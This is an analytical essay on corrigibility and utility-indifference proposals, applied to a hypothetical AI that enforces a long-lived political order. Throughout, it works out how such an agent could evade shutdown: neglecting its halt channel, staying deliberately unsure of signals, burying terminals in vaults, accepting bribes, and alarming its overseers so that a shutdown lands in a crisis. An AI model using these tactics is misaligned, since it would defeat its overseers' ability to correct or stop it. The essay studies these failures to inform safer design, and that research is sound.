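*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could make it feasible for a political order to last a million years. Redundant digital storage could keep an institution's goals from being corrupted, and the institution could store copies of everything it needs to rebuild itself in many places. The essay cites an estimate that natural disasters pose an existential risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, or roughly one in a million per year. If nothing else threatened the order, its expected duration would be about a million years. The essay suggests that an AI civilisation could be even sturdier, since it could survive years without sunlight on nuclear power or stored energy.

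Their claim holds only if people have worked out how to align AGI with the institution's goals, and a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set the institution up and give it the means to defend itself. The institution must then keep its dominance and not meet a stronger alien civilisation. They are most confident that it could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by letting the whole of society stagnate. They are less sure that its goals would never drift. They say they are mostly discussing what is feasible, not what is likely.

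Large utilities alone don't stop exact compensation from working. If the order would last a million years without a press, compensation makes a press worth a million years to the enforcer too, so it has no reason to give up even a day of the order to change the vote.

The effect of an error in the compensation grows with the length of the forecast. Suppose the compensation is slightly too low, so that a press is worth 1% less than carrying on, and the vote has a 0.1 chance of producing a press. The enforcer would give up 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of its forecast to block the vote. That is a tenth of a year if the forecast is 100 years, and 1,000 years if it is a million years.

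An error in the other direction does more damage when presses are rare. If a press is worth 1% too much and the enforcer can raise the probability of one from 0.1 to nearly 1, it would give up about 0.9% of its forecast to do so. With a forecast of a million years, it would sacrifice about 9,000 years of order to provoke its own shutdown.

Whether a shortfall leads to blocking depends on how the utility lost by interfering changes with the forecast. The table assumes a press is worth 1% too little.

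| What blocking costs | Forecast of 100 years | Forecast of 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| One year of order | Costs 1 year, so it does not block | Costs 1 year, so it blocks |
| A 0.5% chance of immediate collapse | Costs 0.5 years, so it does not block | Costs 5,000 years, so it does not block |
| An extra one-in-a-million risk of collapse every year | Costs 0.01 years, so it blocks | Costs 500,000 years, so it does not block |

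The first row is the dangerous one for a long-lived order, because persuading a single major power to vote against shutdown may use up a small, fixed amount of resources, however long the order would last. If getting caught might destroy the order, the expected loss grows in proportion to the forecast, so a longer forecast doesn't change the enforcer's decision. If interference does lasting damage to public trust, the loss can grow faster than the forecast, in which case a longer forecast makes the enforcer more careful.

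Discounting limits these effects but doesn't remove them. With a 1% discount rate and the same 1% error, the enforcer would never give up more than a tenth of a present-day year to block the vote. But a year lost more than about 230 years from now is worth less than that, so the enforcer would still block the vote if the loss came late enough.

An error of 1% may also be optimistic. Suppose the enforcer assigns a 1% chance to the order lasting a million years and expects it to last 100 years otherwise. Its forecast is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 100 = 10,099 years. If the 1% rises to 1.1%, the forecast rises to about 11,099 years, an increase of about 10%. Nobody could estimate such a probability accurately enough to distinguish 1% from 1.1%.

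The enforcer's forecast doesn't need to be right, though. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if the agent's model of the world differs from the true one, the calculation should use the agent's. An enforcer that expected 100 years when the truth was 1,000 would still be indifferent, as long as it used the same mistaken forecast for the compensation and for its decisions. Errors matter when those two forecasts differ, perhaps because the founders calculate the compensation with a separate model that they can inspect, or because the enforcer has learned something since the last update. Founders who don't trust the enforcer's forecasts would have good reasons to want a separate model, but any disagreement between the models would give the enforcer a reason to interfere.

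### What counts as the order

An order might include a peace treaty and the means of enforcing it, but not the rule for shutting down the enforcer. In the running example, a lawful shutdown then takes away 70 of the enforcer's 80 years, and the compensation has to make up for all 70.

If an order includes the shutdown rule, the enforcer must also preserve the shutdown procedure. A change made under the rules can then count as part of the order's life, just as a constitution can survive amendment. Suppose that after a shutdown, human inspectors take over under a revised treaty and keep the peace for 60 years. If only the original arrangements count, the order ends when the keyholders revise the treaty in year 10. Counting lawful successors extends the order's life to 60 years and reduces the loss from 70 years to 20.

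How much this helps depends on the version of compensation. Armstrong's 2010 correction equals the loss, so it falls from 70 to 20, which leaves less room for error. In the version by Soares and colleagues, the compensation is still 79, because it replaces everything the enforcer expected without a press, and the enforcer's shutdown utility doesn't count years of order. A smaller loss would still help there if the compensation failed, since the enforcer would have less to gain by blocking the vote.

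Including the rule also makes some interference self-defeating. If the enforcer seized the ballot boxes, it would break the order it is meant to preserve and could expect no further years of it. Even without compensation, it would leave the vote alone, because doing so would be worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78 years. But suppose the rule doesn't forbid the enforcer from arguing its case, and it can persuade one power to hold out at the loss of one year. That would be worth 79 years, more than the 78 from leaving the vote alone, so the enforcer would do it.

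So the founders would have to say what a fair vote is, how much the enforcer may influence it, and which successors count. Like a list of forbidden tricks, these definitions would give the enforcer a reason to look for cases they don't cover. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could store AI systems that understand its goals and restart fresh copies to judge unclear cases. Several copies could hear the evidence in different sequences, to check that the sequence didn't decide the result. Such judges might help, but only if they applied the founders' understanding of a lawful vote. If they shared the enforcer's goal of making the order last, they would have the same reason to read the rule narrowly.

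The rule helps less if the keyholders want to end the treaty. They may follow the procedure and leave no successor that the enforcer could count as continuing the order. The loss is then as large as before, even though the rule is part of the order. An enforcer could therefore readily accept its own replacement and still resist a vote to abolish the treaty.

The enforcer helps keep the rules in force, so founders could also accidentally make the loss larger by including it in their definition of the order. If they define the order as a treaty "enforced by this system", U_N counts only the years of the enforcer's own control. Years under a successor don't count, so a shutdown is worth nothing and the loss is the full 80 years. AGI and Lock-in makes a similar assumption when it argues that a dominant institution could resist every rival. It assumes that the institution tries to survive and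 keep its coercive power for as long as possible. Such an institution may want control only as a means to its other goals, but this definition would make control the goal. Exact compensation would still make the enforcer indifferent to a press, but its goal would give it no other reason to accept one.

### Threats and bribes

Other people may try to use the enforcer's goal to interfere with the shutdown procedure. A government that benefits from the order might promise to strengthen it if the enforcer stays in power, and an enemy might threaten to attack the order if the enforcer stays.

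Such offers would break a correction that the founders calculated once and never updated. Suppose they fix the value of a press at 80 years, and an ally then promises a pact that will add 20 years if the enforcer is still running after the vote. Like good news under a frozen offset, the promise would make the enforcer willing to give up a year to block the vote.

Armstrong's 2010 construction makes a single change to the utility function, but it avoids this problem if the offer comes before the event that determines whether shutdown happens. It compares worlds with the same history up to that event, and that history includes the offer, so worlds with the offer get their own correction, which makes a press worth 100. The 2015 version by Soares and colleagues also avoids the problem, because it calculates the compensation from what the enforcer expects after each first action, including any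 offers. Over a longer period, it would have to update the compensation whenever a new offer arrived.

With up-to-date compensation, promises that depend on the result of the vote have these effects:

| Promise made before the vote | Value of no press | Value of a press |
|---|---|---|
| A pact that adds 20 years if the enforcer keeps running | 100 | 100 |
| An attack that costs 30 years if it keeps running | 50 | 50 |
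| Help for the order if it shuts down | 80 | 80 |
| An invasion if it shuts down | 80 | 80 |

None of these promises gives the enforcer a reason to influence the vote, but the first two can still affect what it does beforehand. It would give up almost 20 years of order to obtain the pact, or almost 30 to make the enemy withdraw the threat. The last two have no effect on it. If a neighbour planned to invade the day after a lawful shutdown, the enforcer would do nothing in advance to prevent the invasion, unless the same precautions were useful while it was running. The keyholders might then decide that shutdown was too dangerous to vote for, even though the enforcer had done nothing to influence them.

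Compensation doesn't stop the enforcer from taking a bribe for the act of interfering. Suppose someone offers to make the order last a week longer if the enforcer tries to persuade one power to hold out, whether or not it succeeds. If trying shortens the order by less than a week, the enforcer accepts, because v_N is higher for that action and the compensation rises with it. It would accept the same bribe for provoking a press. In Carey's games, a trivial benefit could decide whether an indifferent system avoided its off switch, and here an outsider can supply the benefit on purpose. The enforcer won't give up any of the order's duration to change the vote, but it will use its influence for whoever offers the most, and a very small offer may be enough.

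An outsider could also target the compensation term. In his 2010 paper, Armstrong expects a self-improving AI to keep its indifference unless having it brings a special disadvantage, such as another agent swearing to blow up indifferent AIs. He replies in a note in his 2015 paper that others can penalise an agent for any motivation, so the problem isn't specific to indifference.

That is true, but an enforcer would give outsiders an unusually strong motive. Suppose a state that depends on the order threatens an attack that would shorten the order by 30 years unless the enforcer deletes its compensation term. Keeping the term is worth 50 years and deleting it is worth 80, so the enforcer deletes it. An enforcer could ignore the threat once it had disarmed every state, but not while it was still establishing its control, which is when its founders might most need the off switch.

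## No reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working

Even if nobody threatens or bribes the enforcer, it may let its own off switch decay. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent about to write the software that will control all the heavy machinery on a construction site. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but this would take a little extra time and computing power. An agent with their compensation term will not make the effort, even if U_S heavily penalises machines that keep running after a press.

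Their Theorem 6 generalises the example. Suppose one first action is better for the agent's normal goal, with a v_N higher by ε, and another is better for shutdown, with a v_S higher by δ. The agent takes the action that is better for its normal goal, however small ε is and however large δ is, because it ranks its first actions by v_N alone (Theorem 4).

In the running example, suppose a halt channel carries the keyholders' decision to all the enforcer's machines, and maintaining it makes the order end 0.01 years, or about four days, sooner. Without the channel, the machines would keep running after the shutdown button was pressed.

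| | v_N | v_S | f | Value of a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the channel | 79.99 | 1 | 78.99 | 79.99 |
| Drop the channel | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The enforcer gives up the shutdown channel because the compensating term f makes up for the utility lost when shutdown fails. If the founders assigned a failed shutdown a utility of minus one million, f would rise by a million and the enforcer would make the same choice.

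Soares and colleagues consider this hard to fix, because the method depends on compensating the agent for lost shutdown utility. Their fifth requirement is that the agent act exactly like a U_N-maximiser before a press. Such an agent has to take any extra normal utility it can get, which conflicts with the fourth requirement, that subagents also obey shutdown commands. Telling the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else would not help either, because it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They add that Armstrong's version avoids this failure, but still makes agents take bad gambles, as if they held false beliefs.

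The enforcer would maintain the parts of the shutdown mechanism that it also needs for its ordinary work. It has to command its robots, for example, so it would keep its link to them working, and it could use that link to stop them after someone pressed the shutdown button. It would neglect any part that has no other use, such as a procedure for disarming weapons safely or a way to recall machines built to operate out of contact.

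### When an indifferent agent does shut down

*Human Control* separates an agent's decision to obey from whether the whole system, including its subagents, shuts down. An agent may try to obey and fail because it has already built subagents that don't obey. Carey and Everitt find that indifferent agents may fail in this way, since they don't prepare for a shutdown instruction.

The assumptions mentioned earlier, under which an indifferent agent does shut down, come from their Proposition 16. One is that every first action that is best for the normal goal leaves the agent some way of shutting down completely. If so, a large enough penalty for failing to shut down makes the agent use it. But the penalty can't make the agent preserve an ability that its normal goal gives it no reason to keep.

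The enforcer fails this condition because upkeep of the shutdown channel takes 0.01 years. Even if upkeep took nothing, the enforcer would still fail, because dropping the channel would then be as good as keeping it, and the condition covers every optimal first action. The enforcer would meet the condition only if the channel made the order last longer.

The proposition also requires the human to be vigilant, which means asking for shutdown whenever it would give a better expected outcome. In one of the paper's counterexamples, an AI can manipulate an operator who prefers shutdown half the time, and its normal goal rewards this manipulation. The AI obeys every instruction, but the manipulated operator sometimes fails to ask for shutdown. The average outcome for the human is −1/4, compared with 0 if the AI had simply shut down.

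An agent can also avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that even a well-informed human would not ask for it. The proposition rules this out by assuming that shutdown never leaves the human below a neutral level of utility, whatever the agent has done before. An enforcer that had disarmed every army could easily violate this assumption by carrying out its assigned task.

### Holtman's construction

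In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020), Holtman claims to meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements, given some conditions on the agent's surroundings. Holtman attributes part of their negative result to their model, in which nothing can alter the agent's utility function, so the agent has no reason to protect it. In Holtman's model, the reward function is part of the world, and the agent or anyone else might rewrite it.

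Holtman tests the design in a simulated car factory. Each petrol car adds 2 points to the agent's score until people press a button to stop petrol production, and subtracts 2 points afterwards. Each electric car always adds 1 point. The agent can predict the consequences of its actions perfectly. Without compensation, it diverts some of its production capacity to lobbying people to press the button later.

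Holtman's compensation stops the lobbying by adjusting the agent's utility when the button is pressed. It adds the utility that an agent with the normal goal could get from then on and subtracts what an agent with the shutdown goal could get.

The agent has a reason to preserve its shutdown goal. If it rewrites that goal, it will earn less after a button press, measured by the original goal, but the amount subtracted will stay the same because it is calculated for an agent with the original goal. In the simulation, the agent refuses to change its post-press reward for a petrol car from −2 to 1 or more. It is indifferent to changing the reward to 0.5, because it would still build electric cars.

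If the enforcer deleted its shutdown goal, a button press would be worth 79 years to it instead of 80. With a 10% chance of a press, it would lose an expected 0.1 years by deleting the goal. Holtman's proof compares only actions that are otherwise equivalent, but the formula suggests the enforcer would sacrifice up to 0.1 years to keep the goal.

The formula gives the agent no reason to protect the equipment that a shutdown needs. If that equipment is lost, an agent with the original shutdown goal would also earn less, so the amount subtracted shrinks along with the earnings, as in Theorem 6. In Holtman's simulation, a process will disable electric-car production in step 10, after the button press, unless the agent prevents it in step 3 by building one car fewer. The agent with compensation still builds the car and later produces nothing.

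To fix this, Holtman adds a penalty to the normal reward. The agent loses 10,000 points in any step where an agent with the shutdown goal, if it took over, would expect to earn fewer than 5 points. With this penalty, the agent gives up the car. The penalty does not depend on when people press the button, so it creates no incentive to lobby. Holtman also tries giving the agent only 90% of the compensation, which creates a small incentive to influence what happens after a press but also a weak incentive to lobby.

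Large penalties have their own dangers. Holtman warns that a similar penalty, for any change to the reward function, might lead an agent to build elaborate defences against giant meteorites. An attacker who threatened to alter the function unless the agent handed over two cars would get them, even if the threat was not very credible. If the founders set the penalty for losing the halt channel equal to 1,000 years of order, the enforcer would give up to a year of order to remove a one-in-a-thousand threat to the channel.

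Holtman also found that the agent can exploit the calculation by building a device that detects an agent with only the shutdown goal and sabotages that agent's work. No such agent exists outside the calculation, so the device does no real damage, but it reduces the amount the compensation subtracts. A press then becomes attractive, so the agent lobbies for an earlier one. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage and removes it with a revised compensation term.

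### The dispute over subagents

In another of Holtman's simulations, the agent can build a second petrol-car line and put a subagent in charge of it. One type of subagent stops when the main agent signals it to, and the other never stops. They cost the same to build. The agent is indifferent between them with compensation alone, but with the additional penalty, it builds the one that stops.

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, John Wentworth (2024) tried to design an agent whose child-agents would also respond to the shutdown button without trying to manipulate it. When a reader suggested that Holtman had already solved the problem, Wentworth replied that Holtman's construction basically doesn't work. Before the button is pressed, Holtman's agent acts as though it will pursue its normal goal forever, so it has no reason to give its child-agents a shutdown button. Wentworth suspected an error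 in the proof but hadn't found it.

The reader pointed to the simulation, in which the agent with the additional penalty builds the stoppable subagent, and asked for a scenario in which the method would fail. Wentworth proposed one in which the agent makes only one choice, at the start. It builds either a machine that makes petrol cars forever or a machine that switches to electric cars when people press the button. Wentworth predicted that the agent with compensation alone would prefer the machine that ignores the button, but was less sure about the agent with the additional penalty.

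Working through Holtman's formulas suggests that the simulation and Wentworth's prediction are both right, because the two stoppable machines work differently. The subagent in the simulation waits for a signal from the main agent. An agent that still had the normal goal after a press would never send that signal, so the compensation is the same for both types of subagent. Wentworth's machine responds directly to the button, and would switch to electric cars even if the main agent still had its normal goal. The compensation for a press is therefore based on cars worth 1 point instead of 2, so the agent prefers the machine that ignores the button. The additional penalty should reverse this preference, because the machine that never stops would incur it at every step.

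This matters for how founders connect an enforcer's robots, because the enforcer may have a reason to replace robots that obey the keyholders directly. Such robots seem safer because the keyholders can stop them without the enforcer's cooperation. But suppose the order would last only 10 more years after they halted, even if the enforcer still wanted to preserve it. Under Holtman's compensation without the penalty, a press is then worth 10 years, and keeping these robots is worth 73 years, the same as with no compensation. The enforcer would give up as much as seven years to replace them with robots that obey only the enforcer.

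Soares and colleagues' version gives the enforcer no incentive to keep the shutdown mechanism working. Its v_N counts only cases where the button is not pressed, and the robots never halt in those cases. The enforcer would therefore be indifferent to the connection between the button and the robots if maintaining it took no resources, and would drop it if it took any.

### A channel that enemies can use

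For most goals, maintaining a shutdown mechanism is a minor use of resources. An enforcer also has enemies who could use the mechanism to stop it. A factory's rivals might attack its off switch too, but an enforcer's job is to thwart people with armies. The founders therefore have to decide whose signals count as pressing the shutdown button.

Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that rebels will seize the channel and halt the machines, after which the order lasts 10 years. If their signal counts as a press, the compensation makes up for the lost years. The enforcer still expects 80 years, less the upkeep, and has no reason to resist the rebels. It would not give up even a day of order to guard the channel, and it would do its best to shut down completely after the rebels' signal, so anyone who could steal access to the channel could end the order.

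If only lawful signals count, the enforcer treats a seizure like any other disaster for the order. Ignoring upkeep, v_N with the channel in place is 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 = 76.5 years. Removing the channel would add 3.5 years, which is 350 times what it would save in upkeep, so the enforcer would now go to considerable trouble to remove it.

The enforcer might guard the channel instead. If guards reduced the chance of a seizure to 0.01 but subtracted half a year, v_N would be 0.99 × 80 + 0.01 × 10 − 0.5 = 78.8 years. That is better than leaving the channel exposed, but worse than removing it. To make guarding the better option, the founders would have to ensure that removal subtracted more than 1.2 years. The keyholders would then have to rely on the enforcer's guards to let them through.

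Holtman recommends designing the stop button so that the agent would have to divert resources from its task to press or disable it. In one simulation, the agent leaves the button alone if interfering with it would cut that step's car production by 1%, but presses or disables it if interfering would raise production by 1%. Holtman suggests a stop mechanism in which an operations centre keeps sending the agent signed permission to continue, and silence counts as a press. To defeat it, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key from a well-guarded centre.

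This makes it hard for the agent to disable the button but easy for an enemy to press it. Rebels could press it by blowing up the operations centre or cutting the link, without having to forge a message. If the founders told the enforcer to ignore such accidents and attacks, it would need another way to know whether the keyholders had really stopped sending permission.

Doubt about a signal creates a further problem. *Human Control* notes that an indifferent agent making its final decision weighs its two goals according to how likely it thinks it is that someone gave the shutdown instruction. Suppose the enforcer receives a signal that may be forged. If the signal is lawful, halting earns 1 point of shutdown utility. If it is forged, halting shortens the order from 80 years to 10. The compensation term doesn't affect the choice, because it is the same whatever the enforcer does next. The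 enforcer will therefore halt only if it is more than 98.6% sure that the signal is lawful.

The founders could score a full halt as 1,000 instead of 1. The enforcer would then halt if it thought there was a 7% chance that the signal was lawful, which would make forgery much easier. The compensation makes the scale of U_S irrelevant before a vote, but the scale determines how much proof the enforcer needs after a doubtful signal.

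Reliable verification would let the enforcer obey lawful shutdown signals and ignore forged ones. But an enforcer that could never be sure of any signal, and so never halted, would be just as safe from rebels and would not have to spend resources on verification. By Theorem 6, the enforcer would choose to remain unsure whether signals are genuine.

### Making the channel part of the order

The strongest reply is to make the shutdown rule part of the order, so that losing the shutdown mechanism counts as a failure of the order. The enforcer would then defeat its own purpose by dropping the mechanism, just as it would by seizing the ballot boxes.

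| Signals that count as a press | Channel is part of the order | Value of keeping it | Value of dropping it | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No | 79.99 | 80 | Drops it to save upkeep |
| Lawful only | No | 76.49 | 80 | Drops it to keep rebels out |
| Any | Yes | 79.99 | 0 | Keeps it but does not guard it |
| Lawful only | Yes | 76.49 | 0 | Keeps it and guards it |

The last row shows the outcome the founders want. The enforcer would give up as much as 3.5 years to protect the channel from rebels. An order-preserving goal has an advantage here because a shutdown procedure fits naturally into a constitution or treaty but would be an arbitrary addition to the goal of making cars.

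*Simplifying Corrigibility*, a reply to Soares and colleagues, argues for a similar move more generally. It says that a willingness to be shut down is hard to express as a ranking of outcomes, but a ban on creating unstoppable AIs is not. Creating one would be disastrous, like steering an asteroid into the Earth, so designers can include bans on both in the AI's normal goal. The post proposes a goal that favours low-impact and reversible outcomes, but concedes that nobody has one ready to use. An enforcer could hardly adopt that goal, because its purpose is to make one outcome difficult to reverse, so a specific rule about the halt channel is more promising.

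The founders would have to specify which machines the rule covers and how many of them must respond. Suppose the enforcer has 10,000 machines. If a single unresponsive machine permanently ends the order, one broken receiver leaves the enforcer with nothing to preserve and no preference about what it does with the other 9,999. If the rule tolerates 1% unresponsive machines, the enforcer has no reason to keep 100 of them responsive. It would choose to leave unresponsive the 100 whose loss to rebels would most harm the order, which might well be its most powerful weapons.

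Some subagents may fall outside the definition. Holtman imagines one that builds only petrol engines. The shutdown goal counts finished cars, so none of the simulated agents has a reason to make this subagent stoppable. Similarly, a rule about armed robots would not cover an ammunition factory or a network of informers.

A broader rule could require too much of the agent. Holtman imagines a hobby club, subsidised by the agent, whose members enjoy building petrol engines for its cars. The agent would probably stop the subsidy after the button is pressed, but it is unclear whether the agent should also disband the club or stop its members from starting another with their own money. Similarly, an enforcer might leave behind a militia of volunteers whom it had trained and armed, and who wanted to keep defending the treaty.

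Holtman expects that advanced agents will usually keep control of their subagents anyway, because they may need to give them new tasks. That would help if the enforcer itself received and accepted the keyholders' decision, but it would not give the keyholders their own control over the subagents.

The enforcer could also follow the wording of the rule while defeating its purpose. Suppose the rule requires a working channel, and the enforcer moves the only terminal into a vault that takes six months to open. The channel still works, rebels can no longer seize it, and v_N rises from 76.5 to nearly 80 years. The enforcer could truthfully call the vault a security measure. The founders could limit how long access may take, but the enforcer would still gain from any obstacle they had not thought of. Soares and colleagues compare this kind of design to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding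 a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

The keyholders may also want to change the rule later, perhaps so that a shutdown requires only a majority of the major powers instead of a consensus. If the order includes the rule exactly as the founders wrote it, any change ends the order. If such a change had a 0.1 chance of happening, the enforcer would expect to lose eight years and would try to prevent the change. If the order allows lawful amendments, the enforcer would welcome an amendment that abolished the channel. While the rebels were still a threat, it would give up as much as 3.5 years to persuade the keyholders to pass one.

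The founders could avoid both incentives by treating an amendment as a kind of shutdown button press. Holtman recommends a similar approach, in which the shutdown goal makes the agent quickly accept authorised changes to its normal goal instead of halting completely. The compensation would remove the enforcer's reason to seek or resist an amendment, and the definition of the order would give it a reason to maintain the channel for receiving amendments.

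This is probably the best version of the reply, but it still needs a definition of a working channel that the enforcer cannot evade. The enforcer would also be indifferent to what an amendment contained, so a very small bribe could get it to help persuade the keyholders to abolish the off switch permanently.

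## Managing the news: tying shutdown to the order's failures

An enforcer with an exact compensation term won't give up any of the order's duration just to make a press of the shutdown button more or less likely. But it may give up a great deal to control when a press comes, because it gains if presses coincide with bad outcomes. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news and demonstrate it with a coin toss.

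### The coin and the arm

In the paper's example, the agent's normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. A single observation will tell the agent both how the coin landed and whether anyone pressed the shutdown button. Before that observation, the agent can either do nothing or build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

The agent ranks these options by v_N, the normal utility it expects given that no press occurs. If it does nothing, heads and tails are equally likely given no press, so v_N is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, a press follows every tails, so the coin must have landed heads if no press occurs, and v_N is 1 × 10 = 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, and would give up almost 5 units of utility to do so.

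The arm has no effect on the coin, which still lands tails half the time. The extra utility comes from the compensation, f. After a press, the agent receives U_S + f, and f raises the expected total to v_N, which is now 10. The agent therefore gets as much utility from tails as from heads.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* uses its casino game to illustrate managing the news, but the gambler only reacts to a payoff that nobody updates. The arm works even if the compensation is exactly right for the action the agent has taken.

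The phrase "managing the news" comes from the philosophical dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the world, while causal decision theory recommends the act that would most improve it. In a standard example, a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking, because abstaining is good news about one's genes. In *Causal decision theory* (1988, first published in 1981), David Lewis objected that this amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news". Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* describes the complaint as one about acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would.

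Soares and colleagues say only that their agent's behaviour is reminiscent of managing the news, and the comparison has a limit. An ordinary evidential reasoner would see no benefit in the arm, because the coin is equally likely to land tails with or without it. A causal reasoner with the compensated utility function would build the arm, because the arm causes presses that the function scores at 10. The mistake is in the utility function, which uses an expectation conditional on no press. Changing the agent's decision theory would not help unless the designers also changed that expectation, for example to one based on do(no press), which assumes that something outside the agent prevents the press.

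### The asteroid

Arbital gives a more dramatic example, in which an agent gives a weight of 0.75 to its normal utility given no button press and 0.25 to its shutdown utility given a press, whatever the real probability of a press. An asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits.

If nobody presses the button, the asteroid must have missed, so the no-press part of the calculation looks much better. The agent behaves as if its commitment had cut the chance of an impact from 99% to 25%. It could also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and behave as if it had a 75% chance of winning. Arbital compares the button to an "outcome pump", a device that makes unlikely events happen. With Soares and colleagues' compensation, the agent would act as if the asteroid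 were certain to miss, because it ranks its actions by the no-press cases alone.

Giving weight to the shutdown goal adds a second illusion. The comments on *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, a 2014 post by Nate Soares (So8res), include a proposal to make the agent care about its ability to shut down. In effect, the agent would choose its first action by adding v_N and v_S. Karl, another commenter, replied that such an agent would manage the news from both sides, trying to cause a button press after news that was bad for its normal goal and to prevent one after news that was bad for its shutdown goal.

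The second incentive would be dangerous in an enforcer. Suppose a full halt is worth 100, a failed halt is worth 0, and the halt channel has a 20% chance of being broken. Then v_S is 80. If the enforcer prevented every press while the channel was broken, v_S would be 100. It would therefore give up as much as 20 years of order to obstruct the keyholders just when it could not stop its own machines.

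### Leaving in a crisis

In the running example, the state of the order replaces the coin. The keyholders are equally likely to vote for shutdown in a stable order (100 years) and in a crisis (20 years), so the absence of a press gives no evidence about which state the order is in, and v_N is 80.

If every crisis triggered a press, only stable orders would remain among the no-press cases, and v_N would be 100. The enforcer would therefore give up as much as 20 years to set up such a trigger. A looser link between crises and presses also helps the enforcer, as the table shows. The chance of a press in a stable order is 10% throughout.

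| Chance of a press in a crisis | v_N, which the enforcer maximises | Years the order would really last, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 73 |
| 50% | 87.5 | 72 |
| 90% | 97.1 | 71 |
| 100% | 100 | 70.8 |

The real losses in the last column are small because the table leaves out anything the enforcer gives up to create the link. If creating the link shortened a stable order from 100 years to 81, v_N would be 81 and the enforcer would still create it. The order would then last about 58 years on average instead of 73.

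An enforcer without compensation would have no such incentive. It would count the years lost to shutdown in a crisis and prefer the first row of the table to the last.

The enforcer exists to handle these crises. If Neyman's watchman had tied its shutdown to invasions, it would halt just as one began.

The enforcer would also lose interest in preventing crises. Before the link exists, a measure that cuts the chance of a crisis from 25% to 5% raises v_N from 80 to 96, so the enforcer would give up almost 16 years for it. Once every crisis triggers a press, v_N is 100 with or without the measure, so the enforcer would give up no time for it. The coin example doesn't show this effect because the agent cannot influence the toss.

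If the enforcer learns of the crisis before the press and recalculates its compensation, a press is worth only 20 years. The trigger then gives it an expected 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80 years, no more than it had before. Updating the compensation after every observation would therefore remove the gain from any crisis the enforcer already knew about.

But the enforcer could get the gain back by avoiding news of trouble. It could send warnings from the border straight to an automatic cut-off, or hand the matter to a subagent and stop watching. A press would then come before the enforcer had any sign of trouble, so its compensation would be based on a stable order. Having less information would make it worse at handling crises, but that harm would occur only in cases that end in a press, so it would not lower v_N.

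### Alarming the keyholders

Founders would presumably keep the button out of the enforcer's reach. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent in this position may commit to destructive acts whenever something disappoints it, so that people press the button. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reproduces online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a similar example in which the agent terrifies its user after every setback, because it reasons as if making every setback lead to a press would prevent setbacks.

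An enforcer could give its forces standing orders to surround the keyholders' parliaments whenever a border fell. The keyholders would then very likely vote to shut the enforcer down. Valuing order would do little to deter the enforcer from this plan. Soldiers around a parliament are a serious breakdown of order, but this would happen only in crises, and nearly all of those would end in a press, so the breakdown would hardly affect v_N.

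The plan doesn't have to be reliable. Suppose it fails to produce a press in one crisis out of ten, and the order then collapses immediately instead of lasting 20 years. The no-press cases are then stable orders (probability 0.675) and failed alarms (probability 0.025), so v_N is 0.675 × 100 / 0.7 = 96.4 years, still far above 80.

Thorstad leaves the ban on causing shutdown requests out of the definition of the shutdown problem, because an agent might do well to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. The keyholders would probably be glad of the warning if the enforcer were causing the crisis, but if a foreign army were causing it, shutting the enforcer down would remove their main defence. An enforcer that manages the news has the same incentive in both cases, since only the effect on v_N matters to it.

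*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends a different design, an AI whose goal is to be shut down, and considers the objection that it would manipulate people into shutting it down. The paper argues that this problem is "not so serious", and notes that such an AI would press its own off button if it had one. Giving the enforcer a button would likewise remove its reason to frighten anyone, but it would also let the enforcer easily shut itself down at the start of a war. The founders would have to choose between an enforcer that shuts itself down in a crisis and one that makes the crisis worse so that people will shut it down.

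### Sunset clauses

Founders may want the opposite arrangement, a sunset clause that retires the enforcer once the order is stable. Some early proposals for an enforcer included an end point. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) suggested that an "AI Nanny" might be the best route to a Singularity (the arrival of vastly superhuman AI) that reflects human values. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* describes a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that would delay the Singularity, either forever or until people understood how to bring it about well. LessWrong's encyclopaedia entry *Nanny AI* lists three possible delays: for a set time, until set conditions are met, or permanently.

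Retiring the enforcer when set conditions are met makes the shutdown button press coincide with good news. Soares and colleagues point out that their agent would remove an arm that pressed the button when a coin landed heads. If people tended to shut the agent down after news it considered very good, it would also have a reason to change those people.

Suppose the clause retires the enforcer whenever the order is stable, and this retirement counts as a press. The only cases without a press are then crises, so v_N is 20. Removing the clause would raise v_N back to 80, and the enforcer would give up as much as 60 years of the order's survival to remove it. It would prefer an order that lasted 21 years without the clause to one that lasted 80 years with it.

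The enforcer would do this even if its retirement did no harm. Suppose a stable order would last 100 years with or without the enforcer, which is presumably when founders would want to retire it. An uncompensated enforcer would not object to the clause, since the order would last equally long either way. Compensation would lead the enforcer to give up almost 60 years to remove the clause, because v_N leaves out every order that survives the enforcer's retirement.

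The clause's effect depends on how it defines stability. If it requires ten years without armed conflict, the enforcer could keep it from ever taking effect by letting a small border clash break out every nine years. If these clashes shorten a stable order by one year, v_N is 0.75 × 99 + 0.25 × 20 = 79.25 instead of 20, so an enforcer built to keep the peace would have a strong reason to allow them.

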